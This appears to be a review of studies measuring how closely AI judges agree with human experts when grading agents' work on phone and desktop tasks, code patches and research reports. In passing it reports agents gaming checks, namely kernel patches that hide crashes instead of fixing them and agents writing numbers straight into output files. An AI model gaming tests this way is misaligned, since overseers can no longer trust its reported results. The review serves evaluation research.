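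A larger model agreed less with the annotators. When Jang and colleagues regraded the runs with the full GPT-5.4, it rejected 27 of the 52 runs that the annotators had passed, and kappa fell to 0.51. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest kappa, at 0.79.

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, validated their judges on 126 runs. Their tasks are on live websites, so the results aren't evidence about desktop or phone judges, but they separate two questions that most validations combine: whether the agent completed the task, and whether it saw evidence for what it told the user. Each run received one of four labels:

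- the task failed
- the task succeeded, but the agent never saw the required evidence
- the agent saw the evidence, but its answer went beyond it
- the evidence supported the whole answer

Three judge models chose the same label as the human annotators on 88% to 92% of runs, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.87. Their published rates imply these numbers of disagreements:

| Question | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
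|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Did it also see the required evidence? | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Did the evidence also support its claims? | 9 | 8 | 9 |

The near-perfect agreement on the first question is partly due to how the team defined it. The judge must fail a wrong or incomplete answer, but not one that merely lacks evidence. An agent that recommends a suitable course from memory can therefore succeed on the first question, although Rosset and colleagues would fail an answer the agent never checked.

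Most disagreements about claims came from tasks that depend on pictures. The judge first turns every screenshot into text, and in one run this step omitted the details of a product photo. The photo supported the agent's description of a table with a round top and slim legs, but none of the three judges recognized the answer as fully supported.

### Why benchmark authors often report higher agreement

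The next table compares these results with those of the two judge benchmarks, whose kappas were calculated from the published error rates.

| Runs and judge | Number of runs | Agreement on task success | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CUARewardBench*, most accurate single judge | 272 | 82% | 0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues, median of 30 judges | 931 | 84% | about 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues, best of 30 judges | 931 | 91% | 0.82 |
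| Jang and colleagues, Opus runs | 128 | 89% | 0.77 |
| Jang and colleagues, runs by two other agents | 64 | 78% | 0.49 and 0.60 |
| Nam and colleagues, three judges | 126 | 96% to 100% | – |

Papers that validate their own judges report higher agreement with human reviewers than judge benchmarks typically find, although the best phone judges in benchmarks did slightly better than the one in *iOSWorld*. Better models could explain part of the difference, since the judges in *CUARewardBench* are all open-weight models from 2025. The validations also differ from the benchmarks in ways that make agreement easier.

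The judge and the annotators in *iOSWorld* used the same rubric, with an average of 8.4 criteria per task. A shared rubric had already raised agreement among Google's raters, but the *iOSWorld* results can't show how much the rubric raised agreement, because every judge that Jang and colleagues compared had it. Running the same judge on the same 128 runs without the rubric would measure its effect. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge even more help. If a user asks for "my usual restaurant", the judge receives the intended restaurant, time and party size, which the agent has to work out or ask about.

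Benchmark authors can also remove unclear tasks. People carried out every candidate task in *iOSWorld* by hand, and 44 of the 175 needed corrections. Wang and colleagues took their tasks from other benchmarks and inherited some vague ones, such as "Start chatting in message." The human annotators counted opening a new conversation as success, but the AI judges required the agent to send something. The best judge reached 98.7% on tasks from AndroidLab but only 88.3% on tasks from A3, with the same group of annotators. Clearer tasks may explain the gap, but the AndroidLab runs are also short and contain a lot of text.

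A small sample makes a result less certain but doesn't by itself push it upward. The 95% interval for the Opus runs is about 82% to 93%, which overlaps with the 77% to 86% for the best judge in *CUARewardBench*. A bigger concern is that the small sample comes from a single agent. *iOSWorld* checks this with 32 labeled runs from each of two other agents, where agreement fell to 75% for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The paper attributes the lower Gemini result partly to the smaller sample and to less calibration among annotators. Calibration could matter, but the smaller sample makes the new figures imprecise without explaining why both are lower.

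The last possible reason is that authors adjust their judge on the runs they later use to test it. Jang and colleagues chose between two versions of their judge using the 128 labeled runs. Nam and colleagues compared four ways of supplying the screenshots on the same labels they used for validation. Their chosen method agreed with people on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on length, compared with 58% to 72% for the others. Choosing the best of four methods can't explain a gap that large, but it may have raised the winning score a little. Neither paper shows whether anyone reworded the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes.

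Judge benchmarks have the same weakness when their creators also propose a judge. Wang and colleagues tested for it by choosing the best of the 30 judges on five of their sources and trying it on the sixth. On average, the chosen judge was 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge on the sixth source, so the choice carried over fairly well. But this tests only the choice among finished judges, and the team also wrote the simple method's prompt. Measuring how well that prompt works on runs the team had never seen would require labels from another group.

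## Human and AI review of code that passes its tests

Scripts can grade coding agents more easily than phone or desktop agents because software projects already have tests. But a *patch*, a proposed change to the code, can pass every test and still leave the bug in place, break something the tests don't cover, or ignore the project's conventions. Several teams have therefore asked people or AI models to review patches that passed their tests.

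### How a wrong patch passes

SWE-bench passes a patch if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The developer who fixed the bug wrote those tests as part of the same change, with that particular fix in mind, so they may not catch mistakes in a different fix.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The bug report was about missing values in a function that fits a curve to pairs of numbers, x and y. The project's test deletes both x and y from the same five rows. An IBM agent wrote a patch that drops the missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length. In the test, both columns lose five values, so the lengths match and the patch passes. But if only one x is missing and no y is, the patch raises an error. The developer's fix drops every row in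 which either value is missing, so it works in both cases.

Wrong patches can also pass because the grading software misreads the test results. SWE-bench extracts test names from a log, and in one task from the web framework Django, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found errors of this kind in 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When they corrected the log reader, 79 patches that had counted as passes failed.

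### What maintainers would accept

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, tried to find out how many passing patches a real project would accept. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), it recruited four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. SWE-bench Verified includes 95 tasks from these three projects.

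The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, apparently 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. METR removed leftover debugging files, then placed each patch in a private copy of the project from the time of the bug. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR asked them not to penalize a patch for lacking new tests.

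The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had merged (added to the main code) years earlier, and accepted 68%. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure to adjust for noise in the maintainers' decisions. For example, if maintainers would merge the patches from 34% of a model's attempts, the model's adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points before it. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests in 56% of their attempts but that maintainers would have merged the patch in only 21%, which is fewer than four in ten of the patches that passed.

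METR's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the adjustment because METR treated the 68% as exact. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 17 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes. If that made them more willing to accept those fixes, the adjusted gap is too large.

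A rejected patch may still fix the bug. METR separated rejections for failing to solve the problem, for breaking other code, and for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignores the project's standards. It shows the split in a chart without figures, so it is unclear how much of the 24-point gap comes from wrong behavior. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more accepted patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the problem. Maintainers accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Claude models.

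The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. Counting every patch they rated at least 80% ready as a pass reduces the unadjusted gap from 35 points to 24. About a third of that gap therefore seems to come from patches that needed only finishing work.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and checked this on the 31 patches that had failed. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of the 27 tasks these patches came from. Because the sample is small, the true share of such tasks in METR's projects could be as high as 18%. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests far more often, but it covered only tasks that its model kept failing.

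The agents had no chance to revise their work, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers reviewed the code without the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change. METR doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on agents' ability, and expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. It tested only one agent setup and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap could be quite different for late-2026 models. The gap appeared to widen by about 10 points a year, but when METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the estimate fell to 4 points a year, well within its margin of error.

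### Counting patches that behave wrongly

Extra tests can separate wrong behavior from poor style. *UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write new tests and ran them on both the agents' patches and the developers' fixes. When a patch and the fix behaved differently, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. They found inadequate tests for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. Correcting these results and the errors in reading logs removed 169 passes and changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents. The leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the runner-up.

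*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for relevant code the existing tests never run. The system also generates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests that catch them. It strengthened the tests for about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original ones. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

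Some of those rejections are doubtful, because the new tests derive from the developer's fix and may require things that aren't in the bug report. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 90 Django patches, 60 rejected by the *SWE-ABS* tests and 30 accepted. They overturned eight of the rejections and found that three of the accepted patches were wrong. In seven of the overturned rejections, the test checked a detail of the official fix, such as the wording of a message. In the eighth, the test was broken.

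For each of the other 52 patches, Claude Opus 5.5 then judged whether the bug report required the behavior that the patch had failed to produce. It answered yes for six, no for 32, and unclear for 14. No person checked these answers, so they are weak evidence. But if they are roughly right, many of the patches that *SWE-ABS* rejects do what the user asked and differ from the developer's fix only in ways the bug report didn't specify. In that case, well under one in five passing patches would fail to do what the user asked.

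SWE-bench Verified is now much less trusted as a measure of the best agents. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because models had increasingly seen the tasks or their solutions in training. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI now puts the label "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it publishes its own test results. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, which is lower than OpenAI's audit implies.

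Shen and colleagues found further evidence that models remember the solutions. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the text of each bug report and asked it to write the official fix. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that don't appear in the report, and all of them for 38 of 67 bugs. An agent that remembers the fixes this well would score higher on this benchmark than on new bugs. SWE-bench Pro may not be a reliable replacement either, since OpenAI's own audit in July marked about a third of its tasks as broken.

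### What agreement with each standard means

Researchers can compare an AI judge's verdicts on patches with test results, the developer's fix, or a maintainer's decision. High agreement means something different in each case.

A judge that agrees with the tests can predict whether a patch will behave correctly on the inputs those tests cover. That is useful when running the tests is slow or expensive, and it may be enough to compare agents on the same tasks. But a judge that perfectly matched SWE-bench's original tests would also pass the faulty seaborn patch. Agreement with the tests can't show that a patch is free of bugs or that a project's maintainers would want it.

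Matching the developer's fix is a stricter standard than passing the tests. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, collected 534 crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes, but only 20% of its patches matched what the kernel's developers had done. An AI judge made these comparisons, voting nine times on each patch. It was told to treat two patches as equivalent only if they had the same structure and logic, regardless of variable names. Other researchers had compared patches for 79 bugs by hand, and the judge agreed with them about 90% of the time.

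A patch that matches the developer's fix is very likely to be valid, but a different patch may be valid too. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the two figures as limits and put the true share of valid patches between 20% and 74%. Some of the patches counted only in the higher figure hide the symptom, for example by leaving a function early so that the faulty code never runs. In a separate test with Gemini 3 Pro, letting the agent check whether its patch stopped the crash raised the share of crashes it stopped from 58% to 75%. The share of patches that matched the developer's fix stayed at 15%, and Huang and colleagues conclude that some of the extra successes came from hiding the crash.

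Agreement with maintainers best supports a claim that a project would accept the agent's work, but maintainers' decisions also depend on things unrelated to the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected changes that coding agents had proposed to popular open-source projects. Only 36% of the rejections clearly came from a fault in the agent's work, such as a failed test. Another 31% had reasons such as a duplicate proposal or a lack of activity, and 33% had no visible explanation.

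Acceptance is also ambiguous, since 15% of 364 merged changes needed a reviewer to give feedback that the agent acted on or to edit the code directly. Past merge decisions are therefore poor labels for testing whether a judge recognizes correct code. METR avoided much of this problem by asking its maintainers to decide on every patch and give a reason.

### AI judges at Google and Meta

Few studies have tested AI judges on patches. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of AI judges in software engineering up to August 2025, five of which dealt with patches.

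Shi and colleagues at Google published one of the more detailed tests in November 2025. All 115 of their patches made the test that exposed the bug pass, but the human raters considered only 44 of them valid. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the bug report, the patch and the same corrected rubric as the three raters, who didn't see its verdicts. The published rates imply these counts:

| | All 115 patches | 81 on which raters were unanimous | 34 on which raters disagreed |
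|---|---|---|---|
| Valid patches the judge passed | 41 of 44 | 33 of 35 | 8 of 9 |
| Invalid patches the judge passed | 22 of 71 | 8 of 46 | 14 of 25 |
| Precision | 65% | 80% | 36% |
| Recall | 93% | 94% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

A developer who accepted every patch that passed the test would be right 38% of the time. Accepting only the patches that the judge also approved would raise this to 65%, which is still too low for merging code without human review. The judge is much more reliable when it rejects a patch, since 49 of its 52 rejections were correct. It could save engineers time by discarding bad patches before anybody reads them.

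Fourteen of the judge's 22 false successes were on patches the raters had disagreed about. In these cases the judge may have chosen a defensible reading of an unclear requirement. Shi and colleagues attribute six of the judge's 25 errors to an unclear rubric and nine to the question of whether a patch may include unnecessary changes. In the other ten, the judge overlooked or failed to apply a requirement, which was also the raters' most common problem.

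The developers' corrections to the rubrics raised agreement considerably. With the uncorrected drafts, kappa was only 0.38. The judge did about as well, at 0.39, when it received the developer's fix instead of a rubric, a common setup for such judges. The rates imply that correcting the drafts reduced false failures from 15 to three, while false successes rose slightly, from 19 to 22. The corrections therefore helped mainly because the judge rejected fewer valid patches for differing from the developer's fix, though it was no better at catching invalid ones.

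Google's definition of a valid patch also includes some matters of style. The judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed their tests. In 61% of these rejections, the reason it gave was that the patch broke a requirement in the rubric, which covers design and coding conventions as well as behavior. In another 27%, the reason it gave was that the patch failed to address the cause of the bug. The judge was sometimes plainly wrong. For example, it reported that five patches would not compile, although all five had passed their tests.

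These results come from one model and one repair system working on Google's own code, mostly in C++. The bug reports were also standardized and machine-written, and a judge might do worse with the vaguer reports that people write.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that repairs failing tests across Meta. Once a patch makes the test pass, a small Llama-based model judges whether an engineer would find it acceptable, using ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. Meta discards the patches that the model rejects before engineers see them.

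Engineers labeled 244 of the agent's patches and found 57 acceptable. The judge rejected 83, of which 72 (87%) were unacceptable. Rejecting patches at random would have been right nearly as often, because 77% of all the patches were unacceptable. The judge also passed 115 of the 187 unacceptable patches. Its kappa with the engineers, calculated from these counts, is only 0.12. The judge met the team's goal of removing some bad patches while losing few good ones (11), but a pass is weak evidence that a patch is acceptable, since only 29% of the patches it passed were.

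The results in daily use were similar. Over three months in 2025, the agent sent out 1,589 patches that had passed the judge and the other automatic checks. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and merged 405, or 32%. As in open-source projects, some rejections were not the agent's fault. Of 100 sampled comments, 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed unpredictably.

### Do more reasoning or a second model help?

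The Google and Meta studies used models that are old by late-2026 standards, and neither judge could run the code. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested whether newer models with access to tools could catch wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 Django patches at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering.

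Each reviewer had the bug report and the project with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the tests used for scoring. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional defect, not for poor style alone. Under the corrected *SWE-ABS* labels, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct. The reference here is therefore corrected test results, not the independent verdicts of several human reviewers.

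| Model and effort | Wrong patches passed (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Balanced accuracy | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 63.5% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 73.5% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 74.4% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 64.4% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 | 3 | 65.7% | 2.7 cents |
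| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 71.2% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 58.1% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 | 7 | 58.2% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 68.8% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best reviewer passed 45% of the wrong patches. Reviewers rejected correct patches much less often, with rates of 6% for Opus and up to 20% for Haiku. For Django, *SWE-ABS* rejects about one in six patches that pass the original tests. If one in six patches is wrong, accepting only those that Opus passes at medium effort would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 91%.

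More reasoning helped every model. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. Haiku kept improving at high effort, where it caught seven more wrong patches than at medium and raised fewer false alarms. At low effort, Opus passed 18 patches without any reasoning, 12 of them correct, so its low rate of false alarms at that setting partly reflects a tendency to pass patches regardless of whether they were correct.

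Switching models made less difference than might be expected. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the wrong patches, at about a twelfth of the cost of Opus at medium effort, which rejected 29. Both rejected 22 of the same patches, which suggests that some wrong patches are easier to recognize than others. The sample is too small to show whether the two settings are equally good, and two of Haiku's 90 reviews at high effort had no usable verdict.

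Shen and colleagues did not test the models together, but their counts allow a rough estimate. Requiring approval from both Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort would reject 34 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus alone. It would also reject between four and six correct patches, compared with two. Balanced accuracy would be between 72% and 75%, about the same as for Opus alone. Adding a second model would therefore make review stricter but not more accurate overall, which may still be worthwhile for a team that cares most about keeping wrong patches out.

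Many of the errors seem to come from deciding what the bug report requires, not from missing how the patch behaves. Of the 290 reviews that passed a wrong patch across all nine settings, 111 described the defect that the stronger test checks for. Opus at medium effort passed 17 of the 32 patches tested for behavior the bug report doesn't seem to require, but only one of the six tested for behavior it clearly requires. Some of these passes may therefore be right. Without the 32 doubtful patches, high effort no longer has a statistically clear advantage over low effort for any of the models.

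Of the 27 false alarms, in which a correct patch was rejected, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has. The study counts these rejections as errors, but a team using such a reviewer would probably want to know about the defects. AI models sorted the false alarms too, and no person checked the results.

Memorizing the official fix didn't seem to make Opus a better reviewer. At medium effort, it approved 64% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it could fully reproduce from memory, compared with 27% when it could reproduce only part of the fix. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the memorized fix, or the bugs with well-known fixes may have been harder to review. Testing the same reviewers on private code that no model has seen would help separate these explanations.

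## Judges of research agents

No script can fully check an experiment that an agent has reproduced or a report it has written from dozens of sources, whereas a software patch usually comes with at least some tests, even if they are incomplete. Benchmark teams therefore ask an AI judge smaller questions about the work, or ask it which of two reports is better. How well the judge agrees with experts depends heavily on the kind of question.

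### Reproducing a published paper

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference without using the original authors' code. Each agent had to write code for the experiments and a script to run them all. The team then ran the script on a fresh machine, which helped them tell real results from numbers the agent had simply written into its files.

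Each paper has a rubric structured as a tree. The top of the tree is the broadest goal, that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Each level below splits the goals into narrower ones, until an expert who knows the paper could check each in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these narrowest goals in total. One of each paper's original authors helped write its tree, which took several weeks.

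The judge passes or fails only the requirements at the bottom. Every goal above them gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. For example, if a requirement with a weight of 3 passes and its neighbor with a weight of 1 fails, the goal above them scores 75%. The requirements are of three types, and the judge receives different evidence for each:

- Code requirements cover whether the agent has written a correct implementation of something in the paper. The judge reads the source code but has no record of it running.
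- Execution requirements cover whether a particular experiment ran. The judge reads the source code and the log.
- Result requirements cover whether the outcome matches the paper, for example whether accuracy falls when the method leaves out one ingredient. The judge reads the log and the output files but not the source code.

The judge grades one requirement at a time. It receives the paper, the full rubric and the agent's files. If the files are too long, it first ranks them by relevance and keeps the top ten.

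### What JudgeEval measured

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues graded partial reproductions of only five papers for JudgeEval, their test of judges. Four papers came from the benchmark and one from a development set. They then compared five models' grades with the expert grades. The table gives F1 scores averaged across papers. Random guessing scores a little under 0.5.

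| Judge model | All requirements | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

The team chose o3-mini, which judged about as well as o1 for less than a tenth of the cost. The team estimated that an expert judge would cost about $1,200 per paper.

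Four of the five models did worst on code requirements, and all five did best on results. Comparing a number in an output file with a number in a paper is easier than reading code to decide whether it does what the paper describes.

Agents earned almost all their credit from code requirements. In the main experiment, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 35.4% on code, 1.8% on execution and 0.7% on results. A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only code requirements, the type that the judge grades least reliably.

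The judge's errors also don't cancel out when an agent fails most requirements. If a judge misgrades 20% of the requirements an agent met and 20% of those it missed, an agent that met half of them would still score 50%. One that met 20% would score 32%, because the judge would wrongly pass 16% of the requirements and wrongly fail only 4%.

Five papers are too few to show how much the judge's accuracy varies between papers. Hundreds of requirements can depend on the same code, so one misunderstanding by the judge may produce many errors. Some graded attempts were altered versions of the original authors' code, which may not resemble what an agent writes from scratch. Starace and colleagues also treated the expert grades as perfect, so JudgeEval can't show how the judge's accuracy compares with a second expert's. However, all five models are old by late-2026 standards, and the team expected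 judges to improve.

### Explaining circuits inside neural networks

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did measure agreement between experts on more exploratory research. A circuit is a group of parts inside a neural network that together produce one behavior, such as keeping a running count of a letter. Software can now find many circuits automatically, but people still do most of the work of explaining what each part does.

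The team gave agents 84 circuits from small networks whose workings the team already knew. For each part of a circuit, the agent observed the part's activity, proposed a role for it, and planned and ran an experiment to test the proposal. The agent then described the whole circuit's task.

Two computer science graduate students rated outputs from two of the agents without knowing which agent had produced each one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same outputs as judges. The team compared the lower of the two human scores with the lower of the two judge scores.

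| Question | Outputs rated | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between people and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the description of the circuit's task correct? | 62 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Is the description of one part's role correct? | 110 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Does the planned experiment test the hypothesis? | 110 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

A kappa of 0.96 on 62 yes-or-no ratings means the two people disagreed on only one description. The judges disagreed with the people on roughly four. The judges and the people all had a reference description to compare with the agent's, which makes this question fairly mechanical.

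There was no reference for grading the planned experiments. The raters had to decide whether a plan tested the hypothesis fully, partly or not at all, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the same plan was indirect or adequate. Khan and colleagues considered this question too subjective for an AI judge to grade and left it out of the benchmark's official scores.

The judges' 0.48 on experiment plans isn't directly comparable to the 0.46 between people, because the 0.48 compares two combined scores and the 0.46 compares two individuals. On a second set of 68 outputs, kappa between one person and one judge on this question ranged from 0.23 to 0.59, depending heavily on which person and judge were compared.

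### Checking a report one criterion at a time

Deep research agents search many sources and write an answer or a report with citations. Their tasks rarely have a single correct answer, so many benchmarks list criteria for each report, and the judge decides whether the report meets each one.

For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks and judged whether reports by three models met each criterion, producing 7,347 yes-or-no labels. One finance criterion is whether the report states that breaking a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Two more professionals in the same field relabeled 1,127 cases, and the experts agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.91. Reviewers had sent back 41% of the criteria for improvement at some stage, which helped raise agreement.

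The judges were much less consistent with the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of more than 40 models, had a macro F1 of 79.2%. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the criteria that reports meet and one for those they miss. When a judge and the experts pass about the same share of criteria, kappa is about twice the macro F1 minus one, so the best judge's kappa was about 0.58. Part of the gap could be because the judges received the report and the criterion but not the original task.

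*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found somewhat lower agreement on a wider range of topics, including everyday consumer questions. Nine experts graded 303 reports by three commercial agents, using about 26 criteria per report. Three AI judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) reached macro F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76, which correspond to kappas of roughly 0.43 to 0.52. Sharma and colleagues report that the judges scored at least 12 to 17 points below the best human agreement, which implies a human score of about 0.88.

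Allowing a third grade, "partially satisfied", reduced the judges' scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity. That is plausible, but some of the drop comes from simply having more grades, because random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common grades and 0.50 with two.

Adding short examples to the criteria raised the scores by one to three points, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered them by about 20 points. The rewritten criteria probably no longer matched what the experts meant.

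*DRBench Pro* (2026) also compares three judges with human-reviewed labels. All three agreed with people more when they used two grades instead of three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro again came closest to the labels. The comparison covers 3,695 judgments from only 12 reports, so it provides little evidence of how agreement varies between reports.

### Checking facts and citations

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) reports a 99% correctness rate for its judges, one of the highest published figures. Its 130 tasks require an agent to gather facts that anyone can verify, such as which products meet a price limit, and to cite a page for each. Each task has its own judging program, which extracts the facts from the answer and checks them against the cited pages.

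One evaluator who had not worked on the judging programs repeated 720 of these checks, from two answers to each of 15 tasks, and agreed with the judge on all but 35 (95% agreement). An experienced developer of the judging programs then went through the disagreements with the evaluator and attributed 27 to human error. The team excluded one more, in which two sources gave different years, and counted the remaining seven as the judge's errors. In four of the seven, the judge couldn't read the evidence because it was in a collapsed section of a web page.

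Many of the 27 corrections may be right, since checking hundreds of facts is tiring. But the developer reviewed only the disagreements, not errors that the evaluator and the judge both missed, so the true rate could be lower than 99%. The 95% figure is better for comparison with other studies, because most of them don't correct the human labels after seeing where the judge disagrees. There was only one evaluator, so the check also didn't measure how often two people would agree.

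In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on whether the source of a single citation was relevant and whether it supported the claim. People reviewed all 1,248 reference labels, including 378 hard cases on which judges had disagreed. The best judge of relevance, GPT-5-mini, had an F1 of 0.91 but a kappa of only 0.64. If three-quarters of the citations were relevant, a judge that passed every one would still have an F1 of 0.86. The judges' scores on whether the source supported the claim were too close to identify a best one.

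As in *SWE-Cycle*, the five annotators for *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reviewed a judge's verdicts instead of making their own. They read its scores and reasons on 254 criteria from ten cases and called 97.5% of them reasonable. An annotator can call a score reasonable even if they would have given a different one, so this result can't be compared with the lower figures from *ProfBench* and *ResearchRubrics*.

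Agreement also depends on what a criterion covers. *Autorubric* (2026) compares two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 931 criteria for reports by three agents. The judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis and on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or giving enough depth. The comparison included no human reviewers, but experts may well show the same pattern, because deciding whether a report lists five companies takes less interpretation than deciding whether it criticizes a method well.

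### Choosing the better report

A judge can also compare whole reports. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees and relevant expertise. For each of 50 tasks in Chinese, three annotators scored the reports written by four agents. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote its own criteria for each task and scored every report alongside a reference report.

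When the scores were used to pick the better of two reports, the judge agreed with individual experts 71.3% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. These percentages are consistent with 642 and 616 agreements out of 900 comparisons each, so the difference could be due to chance. With a simple scoring prompt instead of the full method, the judge agreed with experts only 58.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

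Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between the judge's and the experts' average scores for each agent. This is much less impressive than it looks, because it is based on only four agents. Even the simple prompt reached 0.989. Within single tasks, the full method's correlation averaged 0.60, even after the team removed 13 tasks on which the experts' scores were inconsistent with each other.

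In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, five experts each compared the same ten pairs of reports that AI systems had written about their own experiments. Any two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time on average, while GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. It matched the experts' majority choice on eight of the ten pairs.

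The judge's 68% agreement with the experts doesn't mean it was better than they were. If five experts per pair agree with each other 58% of the time, a judge that always sided with the majority would match 72% to 78% of their individual votes. With only ten pairs, the judge's true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

Scoring research ideas gives a similar result. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, such as novelty and importance. The average correlation was 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between the experts and GPT-6 Astra. For a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation with the experts was 0.43. Agreement was lowest on whether an idea was sound, both among the experts and between the experts and the AI judges. This was also the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

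Experts qualified to grade research reports are hard to find, and their time is expensive. For *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), eight finance experts graded 32 reports on eight companies. At least two experts graded each report, and each spent tens of hours on it. GPT-5 agreed with the experts more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did.

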